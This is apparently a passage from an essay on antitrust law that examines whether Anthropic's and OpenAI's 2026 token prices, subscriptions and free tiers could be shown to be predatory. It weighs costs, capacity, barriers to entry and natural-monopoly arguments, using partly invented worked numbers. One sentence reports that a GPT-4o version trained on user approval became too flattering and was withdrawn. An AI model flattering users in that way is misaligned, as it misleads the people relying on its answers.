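Anthropic's reported revenue includes everything customers pay its cloud partners for Claude, while OpenAI's includes only its own share of some sales through cloud partners, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) notes.

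### Anthropic's revenue and its computing bill

Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic's computing bill covers the training of new models as well as inference. Sacra warns that the bill therefore can't be used to calculate a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers. But Anthropic cannot have spent more than $9.9 billion on computing for inference that quarter, and its customers paid $17.0 billion. Even if a court counted all the training as a cost of that quarter's sales, 42 cents of every dollar of revenue would be left after computing costs.

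Some of that money has to cover other costs of selling tokens. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the company does not disclose what it pays each of them. If the cloud companies kept 20% of those sales, an invented rate, they would take about $1.4 billion. The remaining revenue would still exceed the computing bill by $5.7 billion.

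Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, revenue exceeded expenses by about $1.4 billion. Operating expenses leave out a normal return for investors, which an economist would count as a cost. A plaintiff would still struggle to prove that Anthropic's sales as a whole were below cost that quarter, even in the Eleventh Circuit, which uses average total cost.

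Estimates of the gross margin vary widely. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) put it at about 44% for the second quarter, which now looks low. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of computing costs in that quarter, so subtracting all computing costs, including training, would still leave 52% of revenue. A 44% margin would require about $900 million of other direct costs, such as commissions, in addition to all the computing. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher figure. If 85% were the gross margin for that quarter, direct costs would have been only $1.7 billion, and at least two-thirds of the computing bill would have gone to training and other work.

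The accounts are less favourable to Anthropic if a court looks only at additional sales. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and the computing bill by $4.3 billion, which leaves 20 cents of each extra dollar instead of 42. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on the donation charges and on $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. If Anthropic rented that short-term capacity to serve customers it won with a price cut, the rent would count towards average avoidable cost. But it may have used some of the capacity to train models, so the margin on the extra sales could be higher.

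The figures for 2025 could be more useful to a plaintiff. Lorica reports that early that year, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. It may have been selling tokens below the cost of inference, or selling them at a profit and spending most of its computing budget on training.

Anthropic's future costs will be harder to classify. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of which by value Anthropic can't cancel. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand fell short, the company would have to pay for machines whether or not it used them, so any price above the remaining cost of running them would reduce its losses. A steep price cut could then look predatory to outsiders, even though a company that wasn't trying to drive out its rivals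 would do the same.

### Why OpenAI's loss does not settle the question

OpenAI's adjusted expenses in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion, against revenue of $10.0 billion. The reported totals don't show how much of that spending went to serving paying customers and how much went to training, research, marketing and free users. If OpenAI spent $6 billion on serving paying customers, its paid tokens earned $4 billion more than they cost to serve. If it spent $12 billion, it lost $2 billion on them. The operating loss is $10.9 billion in both cases. A plaintiff using the cost of serving paying customers as its measure would have to prove that this cost exceeded $10 billion, or about 48% of adjusted expenses.

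OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of an audited statement. About 81% of its cost of revenue, the direct cost of supplying customers, went to Microsoft. A plaintiff could therefore learn much about OpenAI's costs from Microsoft's invoices, although Microsoft is also a large shareholder and may not have charged OpenAI a market price.

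Gross margins also depend on what a company includes in cost of revenue. A company with $10 billion of revenue might spend $4 billion on serving paying customers and $3 billion on serving free users. Its gross margin is 60% if it counts the spending on free users as marketing, and 30% if it includes that spending in cost of revenue. A margin quoted in the press is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with an explanation of how the company accounts for free users and training.

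### The 2026 price war

When OpenAI was considering price cuts in June 2026, its customers were already complaining about their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern over AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". OpenAI therefore had an ordinary reason to lower prices, since customers might otherwise have used less AI.

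By September, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. OpenAI's average price for businesses on Ramp fell from roughly 77 cents per million tokens at the start of August to 48 cents in early September, when Anthropic's average was 90 cents. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is only about 3.4% of the revenue it would otherwise have had.

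OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the same quarter, which The Straits Times attributes to new models and AI agents as well as "aggressive price cuts". Higher sales can make a price cut worthwhile even if no rival is driven out, provided the new price still covers the cost of serving customers. After an 80% cut, the new price exceeds that cost only if the cost was less than a fifth of the old price. Suppose the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens. If serving a million tokens costs $1, the company still makes $1 on them, but if it costs $3, the company loses $1. A court can't determine from the size of the cut whether the new price is below cost, so the plaintiff would need OpenAI's costs for Luna.

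Ramp's averages are far below list prices. According to Sacra, a million input tokens cost $2 on Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, $4 on Opus 5.5 and $10 on Fable 5.1, and output tokens cost five times as much on each model. Even the lowest of these rates is more than twice the average of 90 cents that businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic.

Cached input probably explains much of the difference, because an AI agent may reread the same files many times during a task. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input rate. If 93% of the tokens an agent uses on Opus 5.5 are cached input, 5% are new input and 2% are output, a million tokens cost 97 cents. If the agent rereads more and the shares become 95%, 3.5% and 1.5%, the cost falls to 82 cents without any change in Anthropic's rates.

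Part of the fall in Ramp's overall average, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, may therefore come from changes in which models businesses choose and how they use them. A court would need to compare price and cost separately for each model and each type of token.

### What independent hosts charge

Outsiders can roughly check serving costs against the prices of open-weight models. Sacra notes that Fireworks, an American company, sells access to Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. An independent host like Fireworks did not pay to train the model. Because other companies can sell the same model, the host has little prospect of a monopoly and little reason to sell tokens at a loss for long. Competition should keep its price slightly above its costs.

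Suppose, with invented numbers, that several hosts charge $3 per million output tokens for an open-weight model, and an AI company charges $10 for a model of similar size. The company would lose money only if its serving costs were more than three times the hosts' price. If it charged $1.50 instead, a plaintiff would have grounds for suspicion, and the company would have to explain how it could serve the model for half the hosts' price. It might have cheaper chips or keep its machines busier.

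A plaintiff could apply this comparison to OpenAI's own statement that Luna is cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. If independent hosts were charging little more than their costs for those models, OpenAI's lower price might be below its own costs. But Luna may be a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so the plaintiff would need to know its size to draw much from the comparison.

Several other things limit the comparison:

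- AI companies usually keep the size of their models secret. The total number of parameters can also mislead, since many models use only a fraction of them for each token.
- Hosts have investors too, and some may be selling at a loss to attract customers.
- A host with idle machines has high costs per token, which a large AI company can avoid by keeping its own machines busy.
- Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so a million tokens from one model may contain more text than a million from another.
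- Some hosts may run a compressed version of a model, which costs less but may perform worse.

A judge might accept hosts' prices as support for the allegations in a complaint. At trial, those prices would probably carry little weight without the defendant's own records, just as the expert's cost study carried little weight in *Matsushita*.

### Why the newest models have not become 13 times cheaper

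The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the general rate.

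The price of the newest models can hold steady while the price of a given level of performance falls, because customers keep moving to better models. Suppose the best model at the start of a year scores 70% on a test and costs $20 per million output tokens. A year later, a new model scores 85% and also costs $20, while a small model scores 70% and costs $1.54. A customer who needs only the 70% score now pays a thirteenth as much, if the small model uses the same number of tokens. A customer who always buys the best model gets better work at the same price per token, but the cost of a task doubles if the new model writes twice as many tokens to finish it.

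Many of Anthropic's customers appear to buy its recent models. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Falling computing costs can therefore raise the seller's margin on its newest model even if the price stays the same.

Both sides in a lawsuit could misuse Epoch AI's estimate. It tracks what users pay to reach a given score, so the decline in price may come from cheaper computing, thinner profit margins or both. A defendant therefore could not rely on it in place of its own cost records. A plaintiff could not treat a steep fall in price as evidence of predation when steep falls are normal across the industry. A higher price for a new model also does not prove that the seller is recovering earlier losses, because customers may be paying for a better product.

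### The $200 subscription

A flat subscription can make money overall while losing a lot on its heaviest users. In the example below, 1,000 subscribers each pay $200 a month. Each heavy user consumes tokens worth $14,000 at API list prices, the extreme case reported by SemiAnalysis. Inference costs the seller a tenth of that. The other numbers are invented.

| Subscribers | Number | Monthly serving cost for each | Total revenue | Total cost | Profit or loss |
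|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 700 | $30 | $140,000 | $21,000 | $119,000 profit |
| Regular users | 250 | $150 | $50,000 | $37,500 | $12,500 profit |
| Heavy users | 50 | $1,400 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 loss |
| Whole plan | 1,000 | $128.50 on average | $200,000 | $128,500 | $71,500 profit |

The plan breaks even when about a tenth of its subscribers are heavy users. If 70 of the light users became heavy users, it would lose $24,400 a month.

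A court would most likely compare a subscription plan's total revenue with its total cost, because every subscriber pays the same price and the seller can't know in advance who will use the most. Similarly, a buffet's prices aren't predatory just because it loses money on its hungriest customers.

A plaintiff that sells coding assistants could argue that the court should compare revenue with cost only for the programmers on the plan. Suppose the court accepts coding assistants as the relevant market, and the programmers are the 50 heavy users and 100 of the regular users. They pay $30,000 a month and cost $85,000 to serve, so the seller loses $55,000 a month on them, although the plan as a whole is profitable. The plaintiff would say that light users who never write code are irrelevant. The seller would answer that it sells one product at one price and never set a separate price for programmers.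 The plaintiff's response would be stronger if the seller had advertised the plan to programmers as a coding tool.

A plaintiff could also challenge a particular decision to raise usage limits. It would compare the revenue from the extra subscriptions with the cost of the extra usage, much as the Tenth Circuit was willing in principle to compare the revenue and cost of American Airlines' added flights. To succeed, the plaintiff would need evidence of how many people subscribed because of the higher limits.

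Metered billing removes much of this problem because heavy users pay for what they consume. Microsoft switched GitHub Copilot to token credits in June 2026, and Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan charges $20 a month per user plus API rates for usage, according to Sacra. The remaining subsidies are therefore probably in individual plans. Anthropic's subscriptions together provided $6.9 billion, or 21%, of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but that total doesn't show whether any one of them loses money.

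### Free access and advertising

Sacra reports that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week in August 2026. OpenAI had just over 100 million paying users a month later, so roughly nine in ten users pay nothing. A price of zero is below any measure of cost that includes electricity, unless a court also counts the advertising revenue OpenAI earns from these users.

OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Spread over about 900 million free users, that is roughly 9 cents a month each. If serving a million tokens costs 50 cents, an invented figure, the advertisements pay for 180,000 tokens a month per user, or about 6,000 a day. That might cover a few short questions, but not long conversations or images. Free access therefore probably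 still lost money in August, although the loss may be smaller than a price of zero suggests and will shrink if advertising revenue grows faster than use.

If a court looked at the full product line, as the trial court in the American Airlines case did, it would add subscription revenue to advertising revenue and compare the total with cost. A competitor with a free chatbot would object that nobody can undercut a price of zero, and that free users are the customers it is trying to win.

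### The records a plaintiff would need

A plaintiff would need discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and from third parties. The most useful records would be these:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Tokens sold by model, customer and type | The quantity of each product, with cached and new input kept apart |
| Invoices, credits, discounts and resellers' commissions | The price the AI company actually received |
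| Logs of which jobs ran on which chips | How much computing went to inference, training, free users and idle time |
| Contracts for chips and computing | Which costs the company could have avoided, and whether investors gave it a special price |
| Usage by subscriber on each flat plan | Whether a plan made money overall and among programmers |
| Free users who later subscribed | How much revenue free access helped to produce |
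| Memos and forecasts from before a price cut | Whether the company expected its costs to fall, and how it expected rivals to react |

Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic has not filed its agreements to buy computing from the cloud companies that also finance it and distribute its models. Those agreements might show whether a low computing price was partly payment for shares or for access to Claude. If Anthropic's records were incomplete, the cloud companies could supply theirs.

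The chip logs would probably matter most, because neither company's public figures separate inference for paying customers from other computing. A company that never kept such logs would have to estimate the split, and both sides' experts would argue over the method. The logs would also have to cover the months when the disputed price was in effect. A yearly average could obscure a short period of below-cost sales, or make a price look too low if the company rented expensive machines for only a few weeks.

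A plaintiff normally gets these records only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so the complaint must rely on public facts. Sidecar could allege that Uber's fares were lower than what Uber paid its drivers. There is no equally simple comparison for tokens. The published accounts would undermine a claim that Anthropic's sales as a whole were below cost in late 2026. OpenAI's operating loss alone would not show that its prices were below the relevant measure of cost. A complaint about one heavily discounted model would have a better chance if the plaintiff could also show that independent hosts charged more for an open-weight model that was no larger.

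## Judging whether rivals would leave and stay out

Below-cost prices pay off only if the seller's rivals leave the market and nobody replaces them when prices rise. A court would judge this from the companies' finances and from how hard it is to start, or restart, selling tokens. Much depends on the defendant. Google could probably outlast OpenAI in a price war, so it would be harder to show that OpenAI, which cut one model's price by 80% in 2026, could drive out Google.

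### How long each rival could hold out

Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses, mainly advertising. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a report that Google's annual revenue had passed $400 billion. A price war that cost Google $20 billion a year would take 5% of that. Google can also raise outside money. In mid-2026 it planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

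A rival that can afford to keep selling at a loss may still choose to leave. Liggett's parent company could perhaps have paid for a longer cigarette price war, but it was trying to sell the business. Meta launched its first paid AI plans only in 2026, so it has little token revenue to protect and might decide that selling to outsiders isn't worth the losses. It would still have reasons to train models for its own social networks, as Google would for its search engine. Either company could resume selling tokens once prices rose, so a court should treat it as a likely competitor even after it had left.

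Anthropic long depended on outside investors, but it now has a large cash reserve. Tully counted $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the company's November share sale, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $131 billion. The sale raised more than $100 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Tully's figure and the sale proceeds add up to about $220 billion. If a competitor's low prices forced Anthropic to halve its own, it would lose $8.5 billion of revenue a quarter, based on third-quarter sales, and the reserve would cover that loss for more than six years if nothing else changed.

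But Anthropic's costs will rise. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above Tully's count, and the company told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to pay for them. They could bankrupt Anthropic if its revenue fell far enough. Yet it can't cancel most of them, so it also has a reason to keep selling.

Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents for each dollar of its $16.3 billion in revenue. The cost figure is an accounting category and may leave out some inference, such as free use. Still, with costs this low, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models through almost any price war. It would more likely have to cut research, and a developer that stops paying for new models drops out of the frontier within months, even if it stays in business. In a market limited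 to frontier models, a plaintiff could argue that dropping out this way counts as giving up.

OpenAI is a more fragile target. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. The full $20 billion would cover six months of its expected 2027 cash burn. Dina notes that the large rating agencies have not given OpenAI a credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive. OpenAI had announced a $110 billion round in February, so losing investors' confidence is a more immediate danger than running out of money.

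A predator could exploit a target's dependence on investors, a method Bolton, Brodley and Riordan call financial-market predation. Low prices hold down the target's earnings, and investors refuse to fund the next stage of its growth because they can't tell whether the company is badly run or under attack. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026, at an annual rate of about $50 billion, but Huxiu attributes this partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released in November. A plaintiff would have to separate the harm done by a rival's low prices from the harm done by better products.

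The same finances make OpenAI an unlikely predator. To succeed, it would have to outspend both Google and a company with more than $200 billion in reserve while still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round. A judge could reasonably doubt such a scheme from the start, as the Supreme Court did in *Matsushita*, unless OpenAI's documents showed that its investors had agreed to pay for it.

Smaller developers would leave the market first, because one failed funding round can put them out of business. Even after they left, the defendant couldn't raise prices while larger companies were still selling comparable models.

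### What happens to a failed rival's models, staff and chips

A bankrupt company's assets usually go to someone else. Texaco became a stronger competitor to ARCO by taking over stations from companies that left Las Vegas. A failed AI developer's computers could also return to the market. If the developer rented them, the cloud company would look for another customer. If it owned them, its creditors would sell them for whatever they could get.

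A buyer might then have lower costs than the company that failed. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion for chips with a useful life of four years, or $2.5 billion a year. It fails after one year, and the buyer gets the chips for $3 billion, or $1 billion for each year they have left. The buyer could make money at a price that ruined the first owner, and the predator would have to drive out the buyer too.

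The models are easier to transfer and lose value faster. A trained model is a set of files that a new owner can copy onto its own machines in a day. But customers want recent models, so a buyer would have to keep training new ones. It would need the seller's staff for that, and they could leave for a competitor. California, where most of these companies are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

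*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) listed Inflection AI, whose investors included Microsoft and Nvidia, among the leading developers of language models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its models. The staff stayed in the industry and the technology stayed in use, but the market had one fewer independent seller.

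A plaintiff would therefore need evidence about who would buy a failed rival's assets. If OpenAI failed and Microsoft took over its models and engineers, the predator would face a better-funded competitor. If the predator tried to buy the assets itself, the government could challenge the purchase as a merger.

### Whether the defendant could serve the rival's customers

The Supreme Court said a judge may end a predatory pricing case without a trial under certain conditions, including when the defendant lacks spare capacity. Suppose a defendant supplies 40 trillion tokens a month and has enough chips for 45 trillion, while its target supplies 30 trillion. The defendant cuts its price below cost and takes 5 trillion tokens of business from the target, which uses all its spare capacity. The target keeps the other 25 trillion and doesn't have to match the price, because the defendant can't accept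 more customers. The defendant now loses money on 45 trillion tokens, while the target has lost a sixth of its sales. To take the rest, the defendant would have to expand its capacity by more than half.

Growth in demand makes it harder for a seller to take on a rival's customers, because its own customers need more of the tokens it can supply. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market and may have grown faster than the rest.

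The defendant could rent more machines, though Anthropic found this expensive in the third quarter of 2026. In December, The Information reported that sellers of Nvidia servers had unsold stock and that rental rates were falling. If capacity is becoming easier to get, a capacity defence that would have worked in the summer could fail a year later. A court should therefore assess capacity in the months when the defendant charged the disputed price.

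A chip shortage helps the defendant during the price war but would help the plaintiff afterwards, because the remaining sellers couldn't easily expand when prices rose. The plaintiff would have to explain why the defendant could get chips during the price war and its competitors couldn't later, even though the failed company's chips would have become available. Long-term contracts might explain this if the defendant had reserved most of the chips due for delivery.

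Some of the companies involved also supply one another. Anthropic has made at least $389.9 billion in cloud commitments to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, according to Kahn, and all four sell models or access to them. If Anthropic tried to take Google's customers with below-cost prices, it would have to buy some of the computing from Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet would be paid for computing used to undercut Google.

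### What a newcomer would need

A new seller restrains prices only if it could enter with enough capacity before the defendant had earned back its losses. The most obvious obstacle is the cost of training. Goldstein and Salib report that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train, and they use $1 billion as an estimate for GPT-5. They argue that these sums are small for a market this size. In their example, a company spends $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on inference, and earns more than $10 billion in revenue.

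But that revenue belongs to OpenAI, and a newcomer would start with none. At those figures, inference takes half of revenue, so a newcomer that also spent $1 billion on training would need $2 billion of revenue to break even, a fifth of what OpenAI earned. If the established companies responded by cutting prices by a quarter, the same tokens would bring in $1.5 billion and still cost $1 billion to serve, leaving enough to cover only half the training. A newcomer that expected this response might stay out. The barrier to entry is the risk of losing money it couldn't recover, and a defendant's record of fierce price cuts would make that risk look larger.

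The newcomer would also need chips, data centres and electricity, much of which the established companies have reserved years ahead. Vipra and Korinek considered computing power a significant barrier in 2023 and worried about exclusive contracts such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Barnett argues nearly the opposite in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). He thinks deals with cloud companies help new developers enter the market, because the cloud company supplies money and machines that a start-up could not afford, and he adds that developers typically work with several cloud companies at once. Microsoft later allowed OpenAI to buy computing elsewhere, and Anthropic buys from all the largest providers, so events since 2023 favour Barnett on exclusivity. They are weaker evidence about a company founded after a price war, which would have to persuade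 a cloud provider to back it against developers in which that provider already owned shares.

Established companies can learn from their users, which could give them an advantage that grows with size. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was minor compared with the savings from scale. Goldstein and Salib think it matters even less now, because developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This requires good problems and software environments, which engineers can build without many users. Too much attention to users can even do harm. In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o on users' approval, then withdrew it because it had become too flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again for work that is hard to simulate,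 such as an electrician's.

The need for skilled staff also limits entry. Vipra and Korinek observed that a newcomer has to hire some of its researchers from the leading companies and pay them enough to leave. A price war that closed one of those companies would make that hiring easier.

The need for a reputation and security approval mostly delays a newcomer. Large companies usually examine a supplier's security before they let employees send it confidential data, and US government agencies formally authorize cloud services. A newcomer can shorten the wait by selling through a cloud marketplace that the customer already uses. An established name doesn't fully protect a company. Mowshowitz mentions "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model in explaining why the company's growth slowed in the third quarter.

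### What it costs customers to switch

A newcomer with a good model still has to win customers, and some of them have built their work around another company's model. Vipra and Korinek raised this problem when discussing predatory pricing. They noted that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for free although each conversation cost it several cents, that companies were building whole businesses on cheap API access, and that nobody knew how easily those businesses could switch providers if prices rose.

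By 2026, customers had more to move when they switched models. A company may have agents with instructions tuned to one model, tools that need its answers in a certain form, and a stored memory of past work. Suppose a company has 200 agents, and an engineer paid $1,000 a day needs two days to adapt and test each one. Switching would cost $400,000. If the company spends $2 million a year on tokens, a 10% price increase costs it $200,000 a year, and it would take two years to recover the cost of switching. If the same agents use $20 million of tokens a year, the increase costs $2 million a year, and the company would recover the cost of switching in less than three months.

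Switching costs may therefore protect a seller least with its largest customers, and a small number of very large customers provide most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. But large customers may also have more agents to move, so the ratio of token spending to engineering work matters more than the size of the bill. The seller could try to charge small customers more than large ones, as Sidecar said Uber did with passengers, but companies that resell tokens could then undercut it.

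Many of Anthropic's customers are still free under their contracts to leave. Kahn reports that the company is trying to change this by offering lower token rates to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the second quarter alone. If such contracts covered most large buyers, a newcomer would have to wait for them to expire.

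Customers who already use several suppliers can move fastest. Routing software such as OpenRouter lets a developer change models without rewriting the program that sends the requests, though the instructions and tools may still need work. Some evidence suggests that buyers use this flexibility. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of API spending after its release, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage two months earlier. Buyers didn't automatically adopt OpenAI's newest model, but some may have stayed with GPT-6, so the comparison doesn't show how many left OpenAI.

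Huxiu also reports that OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding assistant that offers models from several companies. A seller that could raise prices at will would have had less reason to reverse it. Individuals may be harder to win over than companies like Cursor, because a person with two years of conversations stored in a chatbot has no engineer to transfer them and little reason to leave over a dollar or two a month.

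### Open-weight and Chinese models

A predator can bankrupt the developer of an open-weight model without removing the model from the market. Anyone with the files can keep running it, subject to the licence, and a cloud company can start selling access without paying for training. This limits what the seller of a closed model can charge. Suppose hosts sell an open-weight model for $3 per million output tokens, and a customer would pay $4 more for a closed model's better results. The closed model's seller can't charge that customer more than $7. When an open-weight model reaches the same quality, the limit falls to $3.

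Goldstein and Salib put the delay at about six months. Most of their evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for just over $5 million and which far outperformed GPT-4. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's $100 million figure leaves out its research too, and that since DeepSeek published its methods, anyone can build a similar model for about $5 million. Their answer holds for a model of that generation, but it doesn't show that the next one will be cheap to copy, because someone has to do the new research.

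Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is one way for rivals to catch up. Vipra and Korinek were sceptical of it in 2023. Stanford researchers had used ChatGPT's answers to train a small model called Alpaca that seemed nearly as good, but later tests found that such imitations lacked the breadth of the originals. Developers have since learned to copy more than style, but they still need access to a leading model, and the leading companies forbid customers to use their models' output to build competitors. If the companies could enforce that rule, the gap between them and their rivals might widen. Open-weight releases also depend on developers choosing to continue them. Vipra and Korinek thought that Meta gave its models away in 2023 partly because it was behind, so a company that caught up might stop.

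Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and few of the businesses on Ramp use them, partly for legal reasons. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices. Those orders don't bind private companies, but a supplier to the government may prefer to avoid DeepSeek anyway, and lawmakers could extend the restrictions. A business that uses DeepSeek's own app also sends its data to a Chinese company, but if an American host runs the same model, the data can stay in the United States.

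A court could estimate how many businesses would switch after a large price increase by looking at tests in which companies ran their own work on an American-hosted Chinese model and measured the quality and cost. The court would also have to ask whether the hosts could get enough chips to serve the businesses that switched. A plaintiff who could show that the law kept Chinese models out of a large group of customers, such as defence contractors, might be able to define a narrower market without this competition.

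### The natural-monopoly argument

Some scholars think AI will end up with one seller, or very few, whatever the companies charge today. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If developing a model costs F and serving each token costs c, one company that serves Q tokens spends F + cQ. Two companies that each develop a model and split those tokens between them spend 2F + cQ. The extra F is wasted unless competition makes the product better or cheaper. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek applied this reasoning to the most capable models and found a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, but they expected intense competition among less advanced models.

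If they are right, a predator could worry less about newcomers. An investor wouldn't pay for a second model if competition would push prices down to the cost of inference and leave nothing to cover the cost of training. But a natural monopoly could arise without predation, and a defendant would say that its rivals had failed because the market had room for only one company. The plaintiff would have to show that below-cost prices decided which company survived, or made the others fail sooner.

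Goldstein and Salib reply that F is too small to matter. With their figures, one company would spend $6 billion and two would spend $7 billion, so duplicating F adds 17%, and buyers gain from competition if it lowers prices by more than that. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. They compare this to a railroad whose competitors could lay the same track at a cost that halved every eight months. They also doubt that one company could satisfy everyone, because customers like different things about Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

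Anthropic's accounts weaken the first of these points. Kahn reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, against the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers. Tully's quarterly figures fit better if the $9.7 billion is the total for both, but even then computing for research cost three times as much as serving customers. On that reading, a second company with the same research budget would raise the combined cost by 75%, from $9.7 billion to $17 billion. For a company that wants to stay at the frontier, F is the cost of a continuing research programme, much larger than the cost of one training run.

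But competition causes part of that spending. Anthropic spends so much on research because OpenAI and Google do, and a monopolist could slow down. The frontier would then move more slowly, and the cost for a newcomer to catch up would keep falling. High research spending is therefore good evidence that few companies can compete at the frontier at one time, but weaker evidence that a monopolist could keep others out for years.

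Events since 2023 partly support each side. Vipra and Korinek correctly expected that only a few companies would lead. But they described OpenAI as the clear leader, and by late 2025 Anthropic was earning more from businesses. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers had just invented the design behind today's language models, but that two start-ups overtook it. Barnett lists similar reversals elsewhere, such as the fall of Nokia and BlackBerry after the iPhone, and concludes that regulators shouldn't intervene in AI before they can identify harm.

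Barnett's history is a useful warning against treating a large market share as permanent, but it is selective. Google has led web search for more than twenty years, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had kept its monopoly illegally. A leader that eventually loses may first have charged high prices for several years, which could be enough to repay the cost of predation. Barnett mainly addresses government action against partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. His objection about acting too early applies less to a predatory pricing suit, because the plaintiff must prove that the defendant has already sold below cost.

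AI that helps to develop better AI could upset all these predictions. Vipra and Korinek wrote that if models could improve themselves, lasting advantages might go only to established companies that made even larger investments. By 2026 this was a practical concern for investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to build models that improve themselves, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If a better model speeds up its developer's research, a six-month lead could grow with each generation, and followers could no longer get close by copying last year's methods. But the lead might stay the same if followers can use the same tools through an API or an open-weight model.

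### The frontier and older capabilities

Goldstein and Salib agree with Vipra and Korinek that few companies compete at the frontier and many behind it. They disagree mainly about how long a new capability stays at the frontier. A court would have to ask the same question about the market in its case.

| | Frontier models | Capabilities about six months old or older |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Developers already close to the frontier | Any host with chips and a suitable open-weight model |
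| Main obstacle | Continuing research and large reservations of chips | Renting chips and meeting customers' security rules |
| Rivals most exposed to low prices | OpenAI, if investors stop funding it | Small developers and hosts |
| Who could replace them | A large company that bought the failed rival's assets | Other hosts running the same or similar models |

This division makes it harder for a plaintiff to show both that rivals would leave and that they would stay out. High barriers to entry are easiest to prove at the frontier, where most of the remaining competitors have enough money to survive a long price war. Behind the frontier, many companies are weak enough to fail, but others can replace them within weeks if they can get the chips.

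Goldstein and Salib draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that temporary profits on a new frontier model may be what persuades a company to develop it. A defendant would use this argument to present a high price for six months as an ordinary reward for a better product. To connect the price with predation, the plaintiff would have to show that it was higher, or lasted longer, because a rival had left the market.

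Google would be the most plausible defendant in such a case. It has advertising profits, its own chips and a frontier model, while OpenAI depends on investors who have begun to hesitate. If Google sold tokens below cost until OpenAI could no longer pay for new models, OpenAI might stop developing frontier models. But Anthropic would still be competing, with its reserve to draw on, and Google would have to expect Microsoft or another large company to take over OpenAI's engineers and models.

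## Calculating whether the losses could be recovered

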